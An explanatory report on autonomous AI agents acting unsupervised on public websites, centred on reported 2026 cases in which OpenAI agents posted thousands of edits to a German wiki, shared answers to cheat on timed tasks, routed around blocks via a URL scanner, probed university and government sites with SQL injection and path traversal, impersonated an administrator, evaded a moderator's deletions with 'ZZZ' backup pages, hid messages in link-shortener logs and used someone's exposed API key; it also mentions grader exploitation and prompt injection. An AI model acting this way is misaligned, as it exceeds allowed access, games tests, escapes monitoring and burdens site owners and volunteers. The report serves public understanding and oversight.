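# Autonomous AI agents on the public internet: unsupervised scanning, sign-up and posting, and who bears the cost

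## What is an autonomous AI agent, and how does it act on a website?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions to complete a task. On a website, it can open pages, search, fill in forms, create accounts and post messages, whereas a chatbot that only answers questions leaves those steps to the user. An agent is unsupervised when no person approves its individual actions beforehand, even if someone can review them later.

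During 2026 such agents appeared on websites whose owners had not invited them. The best-known case involves OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In a September 2026 statement, reproduced in full in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI called its agents' writing to several internet sites the "wiki incident". One of those sites was DseWiki, a German-language programming wiki (a website whose pages visitors can edit). OpenAI uses the term "agent spam" for content that its agents posted on outside websites without being asked. A month later, in *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026), the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, reported unauthorised edits and heavy traffic from agents it attributes to OpenAI.

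This report uses three terms to discuss who should pay for agents' traffic and the cleanup. The developer is the company that trains the model behind an agent. The operator is the person or organisation that starts the agent. The site owner is whoever runs and pays for a website, including volunteers who host or moderate it.

### One task, step by step

Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, built a test website and had seven agents use it to book a flight, shop and take part in a forum. In the forum task, the agent had to find a discussion thread, read it and write a long reply, which would add content to the site.

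An agent starts with text that contains the goal, standing instructions from whoever built the agent (the system prompt), and a list of tools that the model may call. A tool is ordinary software with a fixed job, such as opening an address, clicking a button or typing into a box. The language model only produces text, so it cannot reach the internet by itself. Some of that text is a tool call, in this case an instruction to open the forum's front page.

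The surrounding program reads the tool call and runs the tool. The tools usually control a real browser, which sends a request to the forum's server much as it would for a person, and the server returns the page. The program then converts the page into a form the model can process. Some agents pass on the page's underlying structure, an outline of its headings, links and boxes, while others pass on an annotated screenshot or a mixture of the two. The model then produces the next call, to click on a particular thread. The cycle repeats until the reply is in the text box and the model produces a call to press the button that posts it. Once the server confirms the post, the model writes a closing message to the operator instead of another call, and the loop ends. All seven agents completed all three tasks, typically within three minutes, though an open-source agent called Skyvern took up to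 ten on the flight booking.

When an agent is supervised, the program can pause before executing a tool call and show it to a person, who approves or rejects it. In an unsupervised run, the program executes the call without asking. The operator may still have a complete record of the calls and replies, but reviewing it later can't prevent actions the agent has already taken, such as posting on a forum.

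### What arrives at the site

The site owner sees none of this reasoning, only the agent's requests. Each request names a method, and the two that matter most here are GET and POST. MDN's *HTTP request methods*, part of a standard reference for web developers, defines GET as a request to retrieve something and POST as one that submits something, often with a lasting effect on the server. Opening the forum thread takes GET requests, and posting the reply would normally take a POST. Web developers call GET "safe" because the visitor does not ask the server to change anything. But MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)* explains that the web server software cannot enforce this convention, so the site's own application has to follow it. On a badly written site, opening a link might delete a page, so an agent told only to read could still do damage.

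Even a request that only reads a page can leave text on the server. The server's log records the time of each request, the network address it came from, the page requested and usually the user-agent string, a label the program sends to identify itself. The sender can put any text in that string or add text to the page's address, so a visitor who may only read can still write to the log. If the site publishes its visitor statistics, other people or agents may be able to read that text. Kenneth Russell DeGraff, a software developer who traced OpenAI's agents across at least 10 sites, argued in a Reuters story on Euronext that models told only to read would have to get clever about leaving information behind.

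An agent can also enter a site through an API (application programming interface) or by signing up for an account. An API lets programs request data in a fixed format instead of a page laid out for people, and some APIs also accept changes. Signing up is a writing request with longer-lasting effects, because the site stores a new member, often after checking an email address, and issues a credential that the visitor's browser sends with later requests. An agent with an account can do whatever the site lets its members do.

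Site owners can manage automated visitors in several standard ways. They can use robots.txt, a public file, to ask these visitors to stay away from some or all pages, but they can't enforce the request through the file, and some AI bots ignore it. A rate limit caps how many requests one visitor may make in a given time. A signed request carries a cryptographic signature that shows which key holder sent it. The signature is much harder to fake than a user-agent string, but it identifies only senders who choose to sign. Signatures can help with attribution, which means establishing which operator and which developer are behind an agent's actions. For unsigned traffic, the site owner has to start attribution from the log.

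### Crawlers, spam bots and the agent that meets a refusal

Automated visitors are much older than agents. A crawler is a program that fetches pages in bulk by fixed rules. It opens a page, adds its links to a queue and moves on, whereas an agent decides what to do next. AI companies run several kinds of crawler. Wang and colleagues list OpenAI's GPTBot, which collects training data, and Anthropic's Claude-SearchBot, which builds a search index, along with programs such as Perplexity-User that fetch pages when somebody asks a chatbot a question. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI admits to 'wiki incident'* describes OpenAI's agents as "well tooled advanced crawlers". That seems to me the wrong comparison, because a crawler would not have found out that it could write to a wiki and started doing so.

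Using a language model does not make a program an agent either. Futurism reported that AkiraBot, a spam tool studied by the security company SentinelOne, tried to spam roughly 420,000 sites and reached about 80,000. It promoted a dubious search-ranking service, mainly through the contact forms and chat widgets of small and medium-sized businesses. AkiraBot used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to write its messages, but a script fixed the order of its steps, and the bot would have spammed the same forms without the model.

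*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from scripts and scrapers by their judgment. Scripts and scrapers perform a single function, while an agent can choose among options and adapt its strategy. The paper treats this as an advantage, and for a customer it often is. The same ability also explains how an agent responds when a site turns it away.

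A server can refuse a request with an error code, a login page or a CAPTCHA. A crawler typically records the error and moves on to the next address in its queue. An agent's loop instead passes the refusal to the model as text, and the model generates whatever next step looks likely to finish the task, such as trying again, looking for a copy of the page on another site, or using a service that fetches pages for other people. The loop itself doesn't make the model treat a refusal as the owner's decision, so that has to come from its training or instructions. If training rewards the model for finishing the task and doesn't penalize it for getting around a barrier, the workarounds that succeeded become more likely in later runs.

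OpenAI's explanation of a more serious incident is consistent with this. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI said they had been pursuing cybersecurity exercises it had assigned and had treated restrictions as obstacles, according to Tom's Hardware. The company said the agents had not developed objectives of their own. This is the developer's own account of a single incident.

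It is hard to say how much of the web's traffic comes from agents, because the most quoted figure covers automated visitors of every kind. Shrivastava's *AI bots are reshaping the internet as human traffic loses dominance* reports that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, put bots at 57.5 per cent of web requests in June 2026. Cloudflare has an interest in the number, since its *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) promotes its tools for detecting automated visitors, choosing which to admit and charging them. DataDome, which also sells bot protection, put the bot share at about 26.5 per cent across more than 75,000 customer sites in the year to June 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Nearly two-thirds of tested websites fail every bot test* (2026). Each company measures its own customers' traffic and must first distinguish people from programs, which Avani Wildani, a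 former head of AI research at Cloudflare, called "a constant struggle" in an interview with Ma and Wong for *Bots outnumber humans online* (2026).

Agents in the sense used here make up a small part of the traffic counted as "AI agents". DataDome counted nearly 25 billion requests in that category in the third quarter of 2026, but the category includes crawlers, and two Meta crawlers made almost half of the requests. Agent-controlled browsers made 58.2 million requests in September, up from 12.5 million in August, according to Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026).

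### Where the agents come from

Some agents reach outside websites while a developer is training or testing them. In training, the developer gives a model many practice tasks, scores the results and adjusts the model accordingly; in testing, it sets tasks to measure what the model can do. If a task requires the web, or the agent finds a way onto it, its requests go to real sites. The developer is then also the operator, and its staff and monitoring software have access to the goals and tool calls, which outsiders cannot see. "Unsupervised" here means that thousands of runs take place with no person approving the steps and no customer waiting for a result who might notice something odd. The developer may never contact the site owner. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, told Reuters that OpenAI had not been in touch.

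Other agents are products that act for a customer. Meta's Muse, which became fully available on 22 September 2026, works in a browser on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in a data centre. DataDome recorded 29.1 million requests from Muse in its first 12 days, in daily patterns that looked more like people's habits than a scheduled crawl. In a sample of that traffic, 8.9 per cent of requests reached pages for logging in, paying, creating an account, filling a shopping cart or submitting a form, and most of those were for forms. The customer is the operator, and the company that runs the virtual machine can keep a record of what the agent does. Customers may watch the agent work, but much of its appeal is that they don't have to. "Unsupervised" here means that the customer approved the task but not each step. If the agent asks before making a payment, only that step is supervised.

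Pattison and colleagues argue that people who may use a service should ordinarily be able to send this kind of agent in their place. Their argument assumes that the agent acts for a user who already has access. A training run has no such user, so the argument does little to justify access for the agents that wrote to DseWiki.

Individuals also run agents on their own machines, most famously with OpenClaw. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it as Clawdbot, and a non-profit, the OpenClaw Foundation, now develops it, according to OpenClaw's documentation. Real Python's *OpenClaw* describes an open-source assistant that runs locally and connects a language model to the user's messaging apps, files and system shell, the command line through which a program can do almost anything on a computer. A central process called the Gateway runs continuously and passes messages from WhatsApp,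 Slack and similar apps to the agent. The operator picks the model, and freeCodeCamp lists Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini and models that run on the operator's own hardware as options. Users can add abilities by downloading "skills", and a timer can wake the agent at intervals to check its task list, so it may act without receiving a message.

OpenClaw contains no model of its own, so its makers are neither developer nor operator in the sense used here. The operator can watch the agent if awake and at the screen. The model's developer receives the text of each step if the model runs on the developer's servers, but nothing if it runs on the operator's machine. In the latter case, "unsupervised" can mean that nobody is able to notice what the agent does.

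An agent's operator does not always control what it does. Whatever an agent reads goes to the model as text, so a hostile page or message can work as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. Ian Ahl, chief technology officer of Permiso Security, exploited OpenClaw agents this way, iAfrica reported. People can also pose as agents. Moltbook, a discussion site for OpenClaw agents, left its credentials unsecured for a time, so anyone could post there in an agent's name. People probably wrote some of the posts that alarmed readers because they seemed to demand privacy.

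### Go-betweens and human visitors

Besides the developer, operator and site owner, most cases involve human visitors to the site and an intermediary service, which an agent uses to reach or store something elsewhere. The Wikimedia Foundation's account includes all of them. The Foundation believes that OpenAI operated the agents, which would make OpenAI both developer and operator. Nearly all the edits it found were tests in "sandboxes", practice pages that general readers do not see. A few changed the configuration of a citation tool, and the Foundation thinks they were meant to turn it into a proxy that fetches data from other sites. Agents also tried and failed to use Etherpad, a public note-taking tool that the Foundation hosts, for the same purpose. If either attempt had worked, the other sites' logs would have shown Wikimedia as the source of the requests.

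The agents read on a much larger scale, making millions of API requests, crawling millions of pages and sending hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, the search tool for Wikimedia's database of structured facts. MDN's reasoning that a safe request creates no unnecessary load on the server, because it asks for no change, holds for one visitor opening one page but may not hold at this volume. The Foundation says the agents' traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of the query service in May. Selena Deckelmann, its chief product and technology officer, warned in Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits* (2026) that such load can shut human visitors out.

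## What did OpenAI's agents do on a German wiki?

DseWiki (Deutsches Software Entwickler Wiki) is about 25 years old and had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. In contrast, *Warum KI-Agenten Website aus Graz kapern wollten*, in the Austrian newspaper Krone, called it a popular channel among programmers. People may have kept reading the wiki after most stopped editing it. Helmut Leitner hosts it from Austria, and someone else runs and moderates it.

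Four researchers found the agents' posts in late August 2026: Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety non-profit Nightingale; Cormac Slade Byrd, a former quantitative trader; Spencer Kitts; and Thomas Larsen. They had gone looking for agents elsewhere on the internet after the Hugging Face breach. On 4 September they published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, based on the wiki's page histories, its public server logs and the posts. They also released their data, which the software developer Simon Willison converted into a database that anyone can search (*OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, 2026).

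Nearly everything known about the events comes from outside researchers reading public records. OpenAI has confirmed that the agents were its own. The German news agency dpa-AFX reported in *OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki* that the company did not comment on the details of what they did.

### From a test edit to 13,000 edits in a week

The first signs of the agents were "test link" edits on a wiki practice page on 11 May 2026, listed in Willison's summary of the researchers' timeline. The technology site tbreak reports that the agents also tried to edit a cluster of German-language wikis. They first succeeded on DseWiki on 24 May and began posting lists of links. The moderator of the neglected site noticed on 2 June and cleaned up what looked like spam.

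In June the agents began to address one another, ask for answers and pool what they had found. From 16 June they made about 13,000 edits in a week, an average of more than one a minute. At that rate, DseWiki received as many edits every 15 minutes as it had in the previous ten years.

On 19 June agents started making backup copies of pages because the moderator was deleting them. Activity stopped on 22 June, then resumed on 1 and 2 July with a short burst of edits on a different topic.

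The researchers think OpenAI stopped the agents on 22 June, because visitors from the company's own networks had begun to appear in the wiki's logs the day before. The timing fits, but the agents could also have stopped because a batch of test runs had finished. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, pointed out that OpenAI's public statement did not say when the company learned of the activity. Even if OpenAI did step in, some agents were back on the wiki nine days later.

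These dates cover only the activity the researchers had found by early September. Byrd told Fortune (2026) that later findings suggested agents were also active before and after the period in the original report.

### How many edits, and how many agents?

Press totals differ because they count different things. The researchers identified about 18,000 posts across all the sites they examined, of which roughly 17,000 were suspected agent edits on DseWiki, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. Reuters reported "more than 15,000" edits on DseWiki in Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, which is consistent with that figure as a lower bound. AFP's *Thousands of OpenAI agents took over German website, researchers say* (2026) put all 18,000 messages on DseWiki,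 which slightly overstates that site's share. Based on a total of 17,000, about three-quarters of the DseWiki edits were made in the week from 16 June.

The reported durations vary too. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* gives six weeks, the time from the first successful edit to the last one in July. Nolan's "roughly two months" fits a count from the attempts of 11 May. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* gives three months, which is accurate only if May, June and July are each counted as a full month.

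Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many agents took part. The agents gave themselves about 3,700 different names in the posts, an average of between four and five edits per name. But an agent could use several names or choose the same name as another agent. AFP's "thousands" of agents is plausible, though it probably comes from counting each name as one agent.

### The task, and why other agents' answers were useful

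OpenAI has not publicly explained what the agents were doing, so the researchers inferred the task from the messages. They think the agents had to look up facts on the web within a time limit and were allowed to read pages but not to post. The agents could post anyway because some old websites accept changes through ordinary page requests. Willison thinks OpenAI's set-up relied on the "quite naïve" assumption that such requests never change anything.

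According to dpa-AFX, the researchers concluded that the task came in several rounds and that the time allowed for an answer fell drastically from the second round on. Some agents also received questions that other agents had already answered. According to Assodigitale's *Rapporto* (2026), many questions were near-copies that differed only in the year, country or US state. Satter and Seetharaman report in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that other investigators recognised the same agents on other sites partly by their obscure demographic questions, such as ones about cancer prevalence in Iowa.

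Sharing was so useful under this design because one agent's search could save others the work. Suppose one agent has to find the cancer rate in Iowa for a given year. It spends most of its time finding out which organisation publishes the figure, which table holds it and how to open that table. If it then posts the table's address, an agent with the same question about Ohio can skip the search and go straight to the right row. The same post can help with questions about all fifty states and any number of years. It can also help an agent whose time limit is too short for the search, as it would have been for many agents after the first round.

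The researchers found that agents also used the wiki to tell each other which questions might come next. An agent that knows the next question can look for the answer before the clock starts. The German agency's story calls the wiki a "digitaler Spickzettel", or digital cheat sheet.

Reading the crib sheet saves an agent time, but it is less clear why an agent would write it, since writing takes time and mainly helps others. An agent that expected further rounds might have been keeping notes for itself, and other agents benefited by accident. Or training might have rewarded agents as a group, so that an agent gained by helping another. The direct requests for answers suggest more than private note-taking, but OpenAI has not backed either explanation, and the wiki's records are not enough to tell which is right.

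Whether the sharing counts as cheating also depends on the exact instructions, which outsiders don't have. The researchers call it cheating because agents could hand in other agents' work as their own. That is fair if the test was meant to measure what a single agent can find in a given time, as timed look-up tests usually are. But the instructions might have banned posting without mentioning shared answers. In that case, an agent that only read the wiki would have broken no explicit rule, even if it spoiled the measurement.

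### What the messages contained

Most of what the researchers describe is working material: answers, links to data, partial results and requests for help. In other posts, agents exchanged techniques for getting round their restrictions and hiding their activity from human monitors, and some messages discussed how to keep communicating after a shutdown. SecurityWeek reports that agents also advised each other on recovering pages the moderator had deleted.

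Agents looked for weaknesses in the wiki's software and discussed cross-site scripting, an attack that plants code in a web page to run in later visitors' browsers. Assodigitale reports that their experiments with it failed. Agents also posed as one of the site's administrators, using an account with an almost identical name, according to dpa-AFX. Impersonation matters more on a wiki than on many other sites because readers and other editors often have only the username to judge an edit by.

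Lukasz Olejnik, a visiting senior research fellow at King's College London, told Reuters that the tampering amounted to a hacking attempt. OpenAI rejected that description after analysing the material. Five days later, when more sites had come to light, Reuters wrote that the agents' behaviour across those sites fell short of hacking and was in some ways closer to spam. These judgments conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different posts. Thousands of edits full of links and figures resemble spam, but trying to plant code that would run in a stranger's browser does not, and its failure doesn't affect whether it was a hacking attempt.

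Published reports focus on the alarming messages, which can make those messages seem typical. For example, newspapers and researchers often call the agents a "swarm", but Ars Technica reports that the agents called themselves that in only three of the wiki's roughly 17,000 posts. About half the accounts on the wiki had names that suggested a link with OpenAI, one of several clues to whose agents they were.

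### One moderator against the agents

The moderator deleted the agents' pages one by one, in alphabetical order. According to dpa-AFX, the researchers wrote that the deletions could not keep up because the agents produced new posts faster.

In a hypothetical case, if a moderator deletes 100 pages a day while agents create 400, the wiki gains 300 unwanted pages a day, or 1,500 in five days. At one minute per page, deleting 400 pages a day would take the moderator 6 hours and 40 minutes, and it would only stop the backlog from growing. Agents could also respond by posting faster.

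Even if the agents then stopped, clearing 1,500 pages at 100 a day would take another 15 days. Leitner told Reuters only that the person who runs DseWiki had spent hours on the actual clean-up. SecurityWeek found the site unavailable when it reported the case in September, but did not establish why.

The moderator's deleting pages in alphabetical order made things worse, because agents worked out the order. On 19 June one of them posted a notice that a deletion sweep seemed to be moving through the wiki alphabetically, and named a backup page to try if the current one vanished. The backup's name began with "ZZZ" so that the moderator would reach it last. As long as new pages appeared faster than the moderator could delete them, the moderator was getting further from reaching it. The rest of the name suggests that the page held data on construction wages, so the agents were protecting figures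 for the task, at least in this case.

The three Zs also made the backup pages easy to spot for anyone who started from the other end of the list. The trick was fairly crude and worked only if the moderator carried on as before.

Nolan writes that the agents tried to keep going after they were caught. The notice partly supports this. It treats the deletions as a deliberate sweep, and the agent's proposed next step was to get round it. But the notice doesn't mention anyone objecting to the pages or any reason they might have to go. An agent that responded to a deletion as it would to a broken link, by making a copy somewhere safer, would produce the same result without any notion of defying a moderator. The difference hardly matters to the site, because deleting the pages was the clearest refusal the moderator could give, and it led to more pages.

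### A civilisation or a security failure?

The report on DseWiki came out during an argument about the Hugging Face breach. Days earlier, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had accused the media and Silicon Valley of underplaying the breach, which he described as an attack by agent "civilisations". Newport's *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* quotes a summary from Patel's podcast in which three secret civilisations formed one after another inside OpenAI over three months, each growing from the ruins of the last. Newport, a computer scientist trying to calm the anxiety such accounts were causing, observed that people somehow find a swarm scarier than a single entity acting alone.

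Gary Marcus, a researcher and prominent critic of the AI industry, wrote that the agents had done troubling things, but that talk of civilisations risked turning an avoidable failure of security and governance into "AI-safety theater". In his view, a story about scheming machine societies draws attention away from the company that built the test environment and was supposed to watch it. Willison notes that Marcus used the wiki case to argue for a congressional investigation of OpenAI.

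Patel and Marcus were both writing about Hugging Face, where far more agent messages survive and where the agents broke into another company's servers. Their arguments apply only partly to DseWiki.

Some continuity between agents supports Patel's side. Text on the wiki outlasted the runs that produced it, so an agent that started on 20 June could use what another had learned on the 17th. Agents also adopted conventions, such as the ZZZ names, and warned each other of deletions. But a civilisation in the ordinary sense would need more than that, above all some purpose beyond the task its members were given. The posts that the researchers describe are about getting answers, getting past obstacles to answers, or keeping the pages that held the answers. Reuters compared the agents to people sitting an exam who write on a lavatory wall, and such people can do all of this without forming a society.

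Marcus's reading explains how the agents were able to post. OpenAI released a large number of unsupervised agents onto the live web with a ban on posting that failed, and the activity went on for four weeks before anything appears to have stopped it. A tighter block or closer monitoring would probably have prevented this. But his reading doesn't explain how the agents behaved once they could post. When somebody deleted files on DseWiki in alphabetical order, the agents renamed their copies in response. An ordinary program with a security flaw would not do this, and a spam bot would likely keep posting the same spam.

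Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, draws a more limited conclusion than Patel. Clark, who co-founded OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, suspects that more capable agents will increasingly find ways to set up their own communication channels, and worries that these channels make it easier for them to develop goals their makers never intended. DseWiki is good evidence for the first claim but offers little for the second, since the agents seem to have pursued the goal they were given, by means they were not supposed to use. Maurice Chiodo of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, who reviewed some of the messages for Reuters, likewise compared them to an "underground network" bent on completing a mission.

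OpenAI classed the case as misalignment, the industry's word for a model that does not do what people intended. The company considered it similar to cases it had already disclosed and unrelated to the Hugging Face breach. Von Arx agrees that OpenAI almost certainly did not want its agents to do this, but disagrees with the company about how much it matters. OpenAI's category covers anything from a model that ignores a formatting instruction to one that breaks into a server, so it indicates very little about severity. Calling the case misalignment also places the fault in the model's behaviour and leaves out the ban on posting, which failed to stop it.

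Leitner, whose wikis the agents used, told Reuters that the AI was doing what it was created to do and that responsibility lay with "the people and organizations behind it".

### What the wiki's records cannot settle

The posts show what agents wrote, and the logs show when and from where. Neither includes the models' chains of thought, the text they generated for themselves before each step. Without that text and the agents' instructions, it is unclear whether an agent that posted about hiding from monitors had concluded that its behaviour was forbidden or had copied advice off the wiki without reaching that conclusion. A chain of thought would at least distinguish those cases, though it is not a perfect guide to why a model acts as it does.

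The records also leave out every agent that wrote nothing on the wiki. An agent that found the wiki but decided that using it would be cheating would have left no post, and perhaps only a line in a log. Outsiders can't tell whether the 3,700 names represent most of the agents in the task or a small minority.

In the same newsletter, Clark describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents received 71 mathematical problems, a shared bulletin board and a rule against cheating. After about an hour, with 37 problems solved, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader, and within 27 minutes agents had used it to fake solutions to the other 34. The researchers had complete records, so they could sort the agents by conduct. Nine per cent exploited the flaw, another 5 per cent joined in after hesitating, some 24 per cent refused and raised the alarm, and 62 per cent never learned what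 was going on. An outsider who saw only the fake solutions might have concluded that the whole group was cheating. The proportions on DseWiki may have been entirely different, but only OpenAI could work them out.

Investigators of the Hugging Face breach had chains of thought, tool calls and more than 70,000 messages and files, yet the essayist Venkatesh Rao describes opinion as still split between people who see "machine civilization" and people who see poorly secured software. Transcripts won't settle part of that disagreement because it is about which words to use.

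OpenAI's records could probably show how the agents came to choose DseWiki. When the researchers were working out where to look for agents, they asked Kimi K3, a Chinese language model, to name old software that agents might be able to write to, and the software behind DseWiki came second in its list of wikis. A model can evidently know about such sites from its general training. That explains the type of site, but not why so many agents ended up on the same one.

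Willison suggests that reinforcement learning, the training on scored practice tasks, may have built the wiki's address into the model. Agents that happened to use DseWiki would have scored better, and later agents would have been disposed to go there from the start. The brief return in July, on a different topic, would fit this explanation, but the July agents could equally have found the wiki by the same kind of search as the first ones, or followed a link that earlier agents left on another site. The transcripts should show whether agents went to DseWiki directly or searched for it first, but OpenAI has not said which.

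## How did agents come to use scanners, link shorteners and new accounts?

OpenAI's agents used DseWiki as a place to write. To reach pages they could not open directly, agents used services that open pages for other people. One of these services, urlquery.net, has public records that begin months before the wiki's. It is a free scanner for web addresses. Users can paste in a suspicious link, and urlquery opens the page in its own browser and publishes a report of what loaded.

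Visitors can also use a scanner like this to get around a block, because the request reaches the target from urlquery's network address instead of theirs, and they can read the result in the report. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search of these reports on behalf of Transluce, a non-profit research lab that works on AI oversight. The researchers found about 30,000 scans between November 2025 and September 2026 that may have come from agents, and published the data.

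The earliest clear case dates from 6 March 2026, when an agent was trying to get Thai drug-enforcement statistics. Its direct request failed, and so did an attempt through a service that turns pages into plain text. The agent then packed a small program into a web address for the scanner urlquery to open. A browser that opens such an address runs the program, so the scanner's browser could do more for the agent than load one page. This was a different use of urlquery from looking up a page, which is fairly close to what the service is for.

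The same technique turns up in thousands of requests from mid-April. Many of them went to the data sources that the DseWiki agents were using, and the traffic collapsed on the day the wiki went quiet, which *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* gives as 22 June. Because activity stopped on two unrelated sites at once, the cause probably lay with the operator and not with anything the wiki's moderator did.

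Cable and colleagues also found weaker traces from November 2025, in bursts of requests for historical theme-park figures and Thai government data. They are less sure that the same agents sent these requests. They suggest that agents may have learned the behaviour over one or more training runs, since the record goes from simple look-ups in November to working around access limits in March and testing sites for security flaws in May and June. However, they claim only that the evidence is consistent with this.

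The caution is right, because an increase in the number of scans could produce much the same sequence. Suppose agents have always tried to break into a site about three times in every 30,000 scans. A few hundred scans in March would then most likely include no attempts, while the thousands sent from mid-April onwards would include one or two, even if no agent had learned anything in between. The researchers also trust the November traces less than any other part of the sequence. OpenAI could test whether the agents' behaviour changed by comparing successive versions of the model on the same task.

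After the scans stopped in June, Cable and colleagues found similar activity as late as 16 September, and Kahn and Nolan (2026) wrote in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* that it may have continued until 20 September. The latest requests seemed to involve failed attempts to break into a cryptocurrency exchange and trade on it. On 18 August, OpenAI had announced stricter controls on its unreleased models, so if these agents were OpenAI's, the controls did not stop them. However, resemblance to earlier scans is weaker evidence of who ran them than shared targets and a shared stopping day, and anyone can use urlquery.

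### Three sites that turned agents away

On three occasions in the urlquery records, agents that could not get their data then tested the site for weaknesses. In each case the task was an ordinary look-up.

The first case was at the University of New Mexico's Digital Library, on 25 and 26 May. The agents were looking for a photograph, according to Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia*. When normal requests failed, they sent seven probes. Some used SQL injection, which hides a database command in a search term, and others used path traversal, which requests files outside the folder a server is meant to share. Neither appears to have worked.

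Two days later, agents requested US education figures from Data USA, a free site that Deloitte, the company Datawheel and a group at MIT run to make government data easier to use. The site's API returned errors. The agents then sent twelve more requests, trying to exploit the API in various ways, again without apparent success.

On 20 and 21 June, the agents turned to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government body that publishes health statistics, to get a file of pharmaceutical data. Cloudflare's firewall blocked the download and then their attempts at an exploit. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026), they then fetched the file from the institute's pre-production server, where staff test changes before publishing them.

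Cable and colleagues judge the activity at all three sites minor. The agents sent few probes, nineteen at the first two sites compared with some 30,000 scans, and the researchers saw no evidence that any probe exploited a weakness. The file from the Australian server was already public, so the agents exposed nothing.

"Minor" describes the harm better than the conduct. In Australia, the institute had refused automated visitors by the usual means, but the agents still got the file. They didn't need to break anything, because the institute had left another route to the file open, and an agent that tries one thing after another will eventually try it. The judgement also covers only what the agents did through urlquery. In the same month, an OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal and reached non-public files, as the prime minister later confirmed.

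Cable and colleagues link the Australian and Data USA attempts to the DseWiki agents by their shared targets, tactics and timing, but make no such direct link for New Mexico. Kahn and Nolan connect the first two to the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which is not what Cable and colleagues found.

### A disposable mailbox

On 14 June, agents used urlquery's browser to open an inbox at a disposable email service, which gives out free working addresses without asking for a name or password. They then used the new address to try to register an account with urlquery itself.

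Many sites email new members a link to click, which confirms that whoever is signing up can read mail at that address. This worked tolerably well as a test for human users when creating a mailbox took some effort, but an agent with a browser can create one in a few steps. The 14 June agents used the scanner's browser, so they did not need their own.

Cable and colleagues do not claim that the registration succeeded, but they are concerned that urlquery lets account holders mark their scans as private. Everything known about these agents' use of the service comes from reports that urlquery published by default. If some agents got accounts and chose the private setting, their scans would be missing from the 30,000, and outsiders could not tell whether a drop in public scans meant that the agents were scanning less or scanning privately. Urlquery could check its own records for private scans,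 and OpenAI could check the transcripts of the runs.

Agents may have signed up for accounts to get more scans rather than to hide their activity, since free services often give registered users a larger allowance. The attempts on the Australian institute appeared in public reports six days later, so at least some agents were still scanning in the open.

Private scans are not the only missing records. In *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) spent 48 hours investigating the same activity for the company Asymmetric Security, using only public data. They found that some of the agents' methods left records that were erased or out of reach. They concluded that public information cannot rule out access to sensitive data, though this gives no reason to think that such access happened.

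Agents elsewhere also obtained identities when a site asked for them. The DseWiki researchers report that the agents there seem to have obtained disposable email addresses, among other things. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that an agent in one of its tests invented several online identities to press the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code, which the maintainer refused.

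### Link shorteners, paste sites and a chemistry wiki

Within hours of the DseWiki report, volunteers began looking for other sites where agents had left text for one another, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of the sites they found were small and old: a wiki about puzzle games, a hobbyist site on text-editing software, and the personal websites of two Polish tech workers.

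One was a wiki for Advanced Placement Chemistry, a university-level course for American high-school students, which a Massachusetts teacher set up in 2008. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that agents made close to 30 edits there between May and July. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, agents wrote the address of one page on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's website in ten different ways. They may have been testing which version the wiki would preserve intact.

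A paste site stores text that a visitor submits and gives it a web address to share. In May and June, agents left nearly 120 messages on a Polish paste site about collecting cancer statistics from the state of Iowa, and used them to assign one another the next tasks. Most of the messages date from 16 June, the day the surge of edits on DseWiki began. Another post listed six ways to download two US budget documents, and links to the same files appeared on a video-game wiki.

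Agents also hid messages in two link shorteners run by universities, Toronto and Vanderbilt. A link shortener turns a long address into a short one and counts how often people follow it. Both universities published these statistics, including details supplied by each visitor's browser, so agents could leave messages in those details without submitting a form.

Agents created more than two dozen links on Vanderbilt's link shortener and requested a single campus news address tens of thousands of times. The entries they left included more than 200 queries to the FBI's crime statistics database, which requires an access key. Some of the queries used a working key that belonged to somebody else. Kenneth DeGraff, who found the entries, told Nolan that the agents had been searching the web for keys that people had left exposed, and that one came from an obscure page on the code-sharing site GitHub.

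The crime figures are public and almost anyone can get a key, so the researchers did not regard this as hacking a private FBI database. The key's owner was still worse off, because a key that had been on a page few people visited now also appeared in a university's public statistics. DeGraff did not test the key, and reported it to the FBI and the university.

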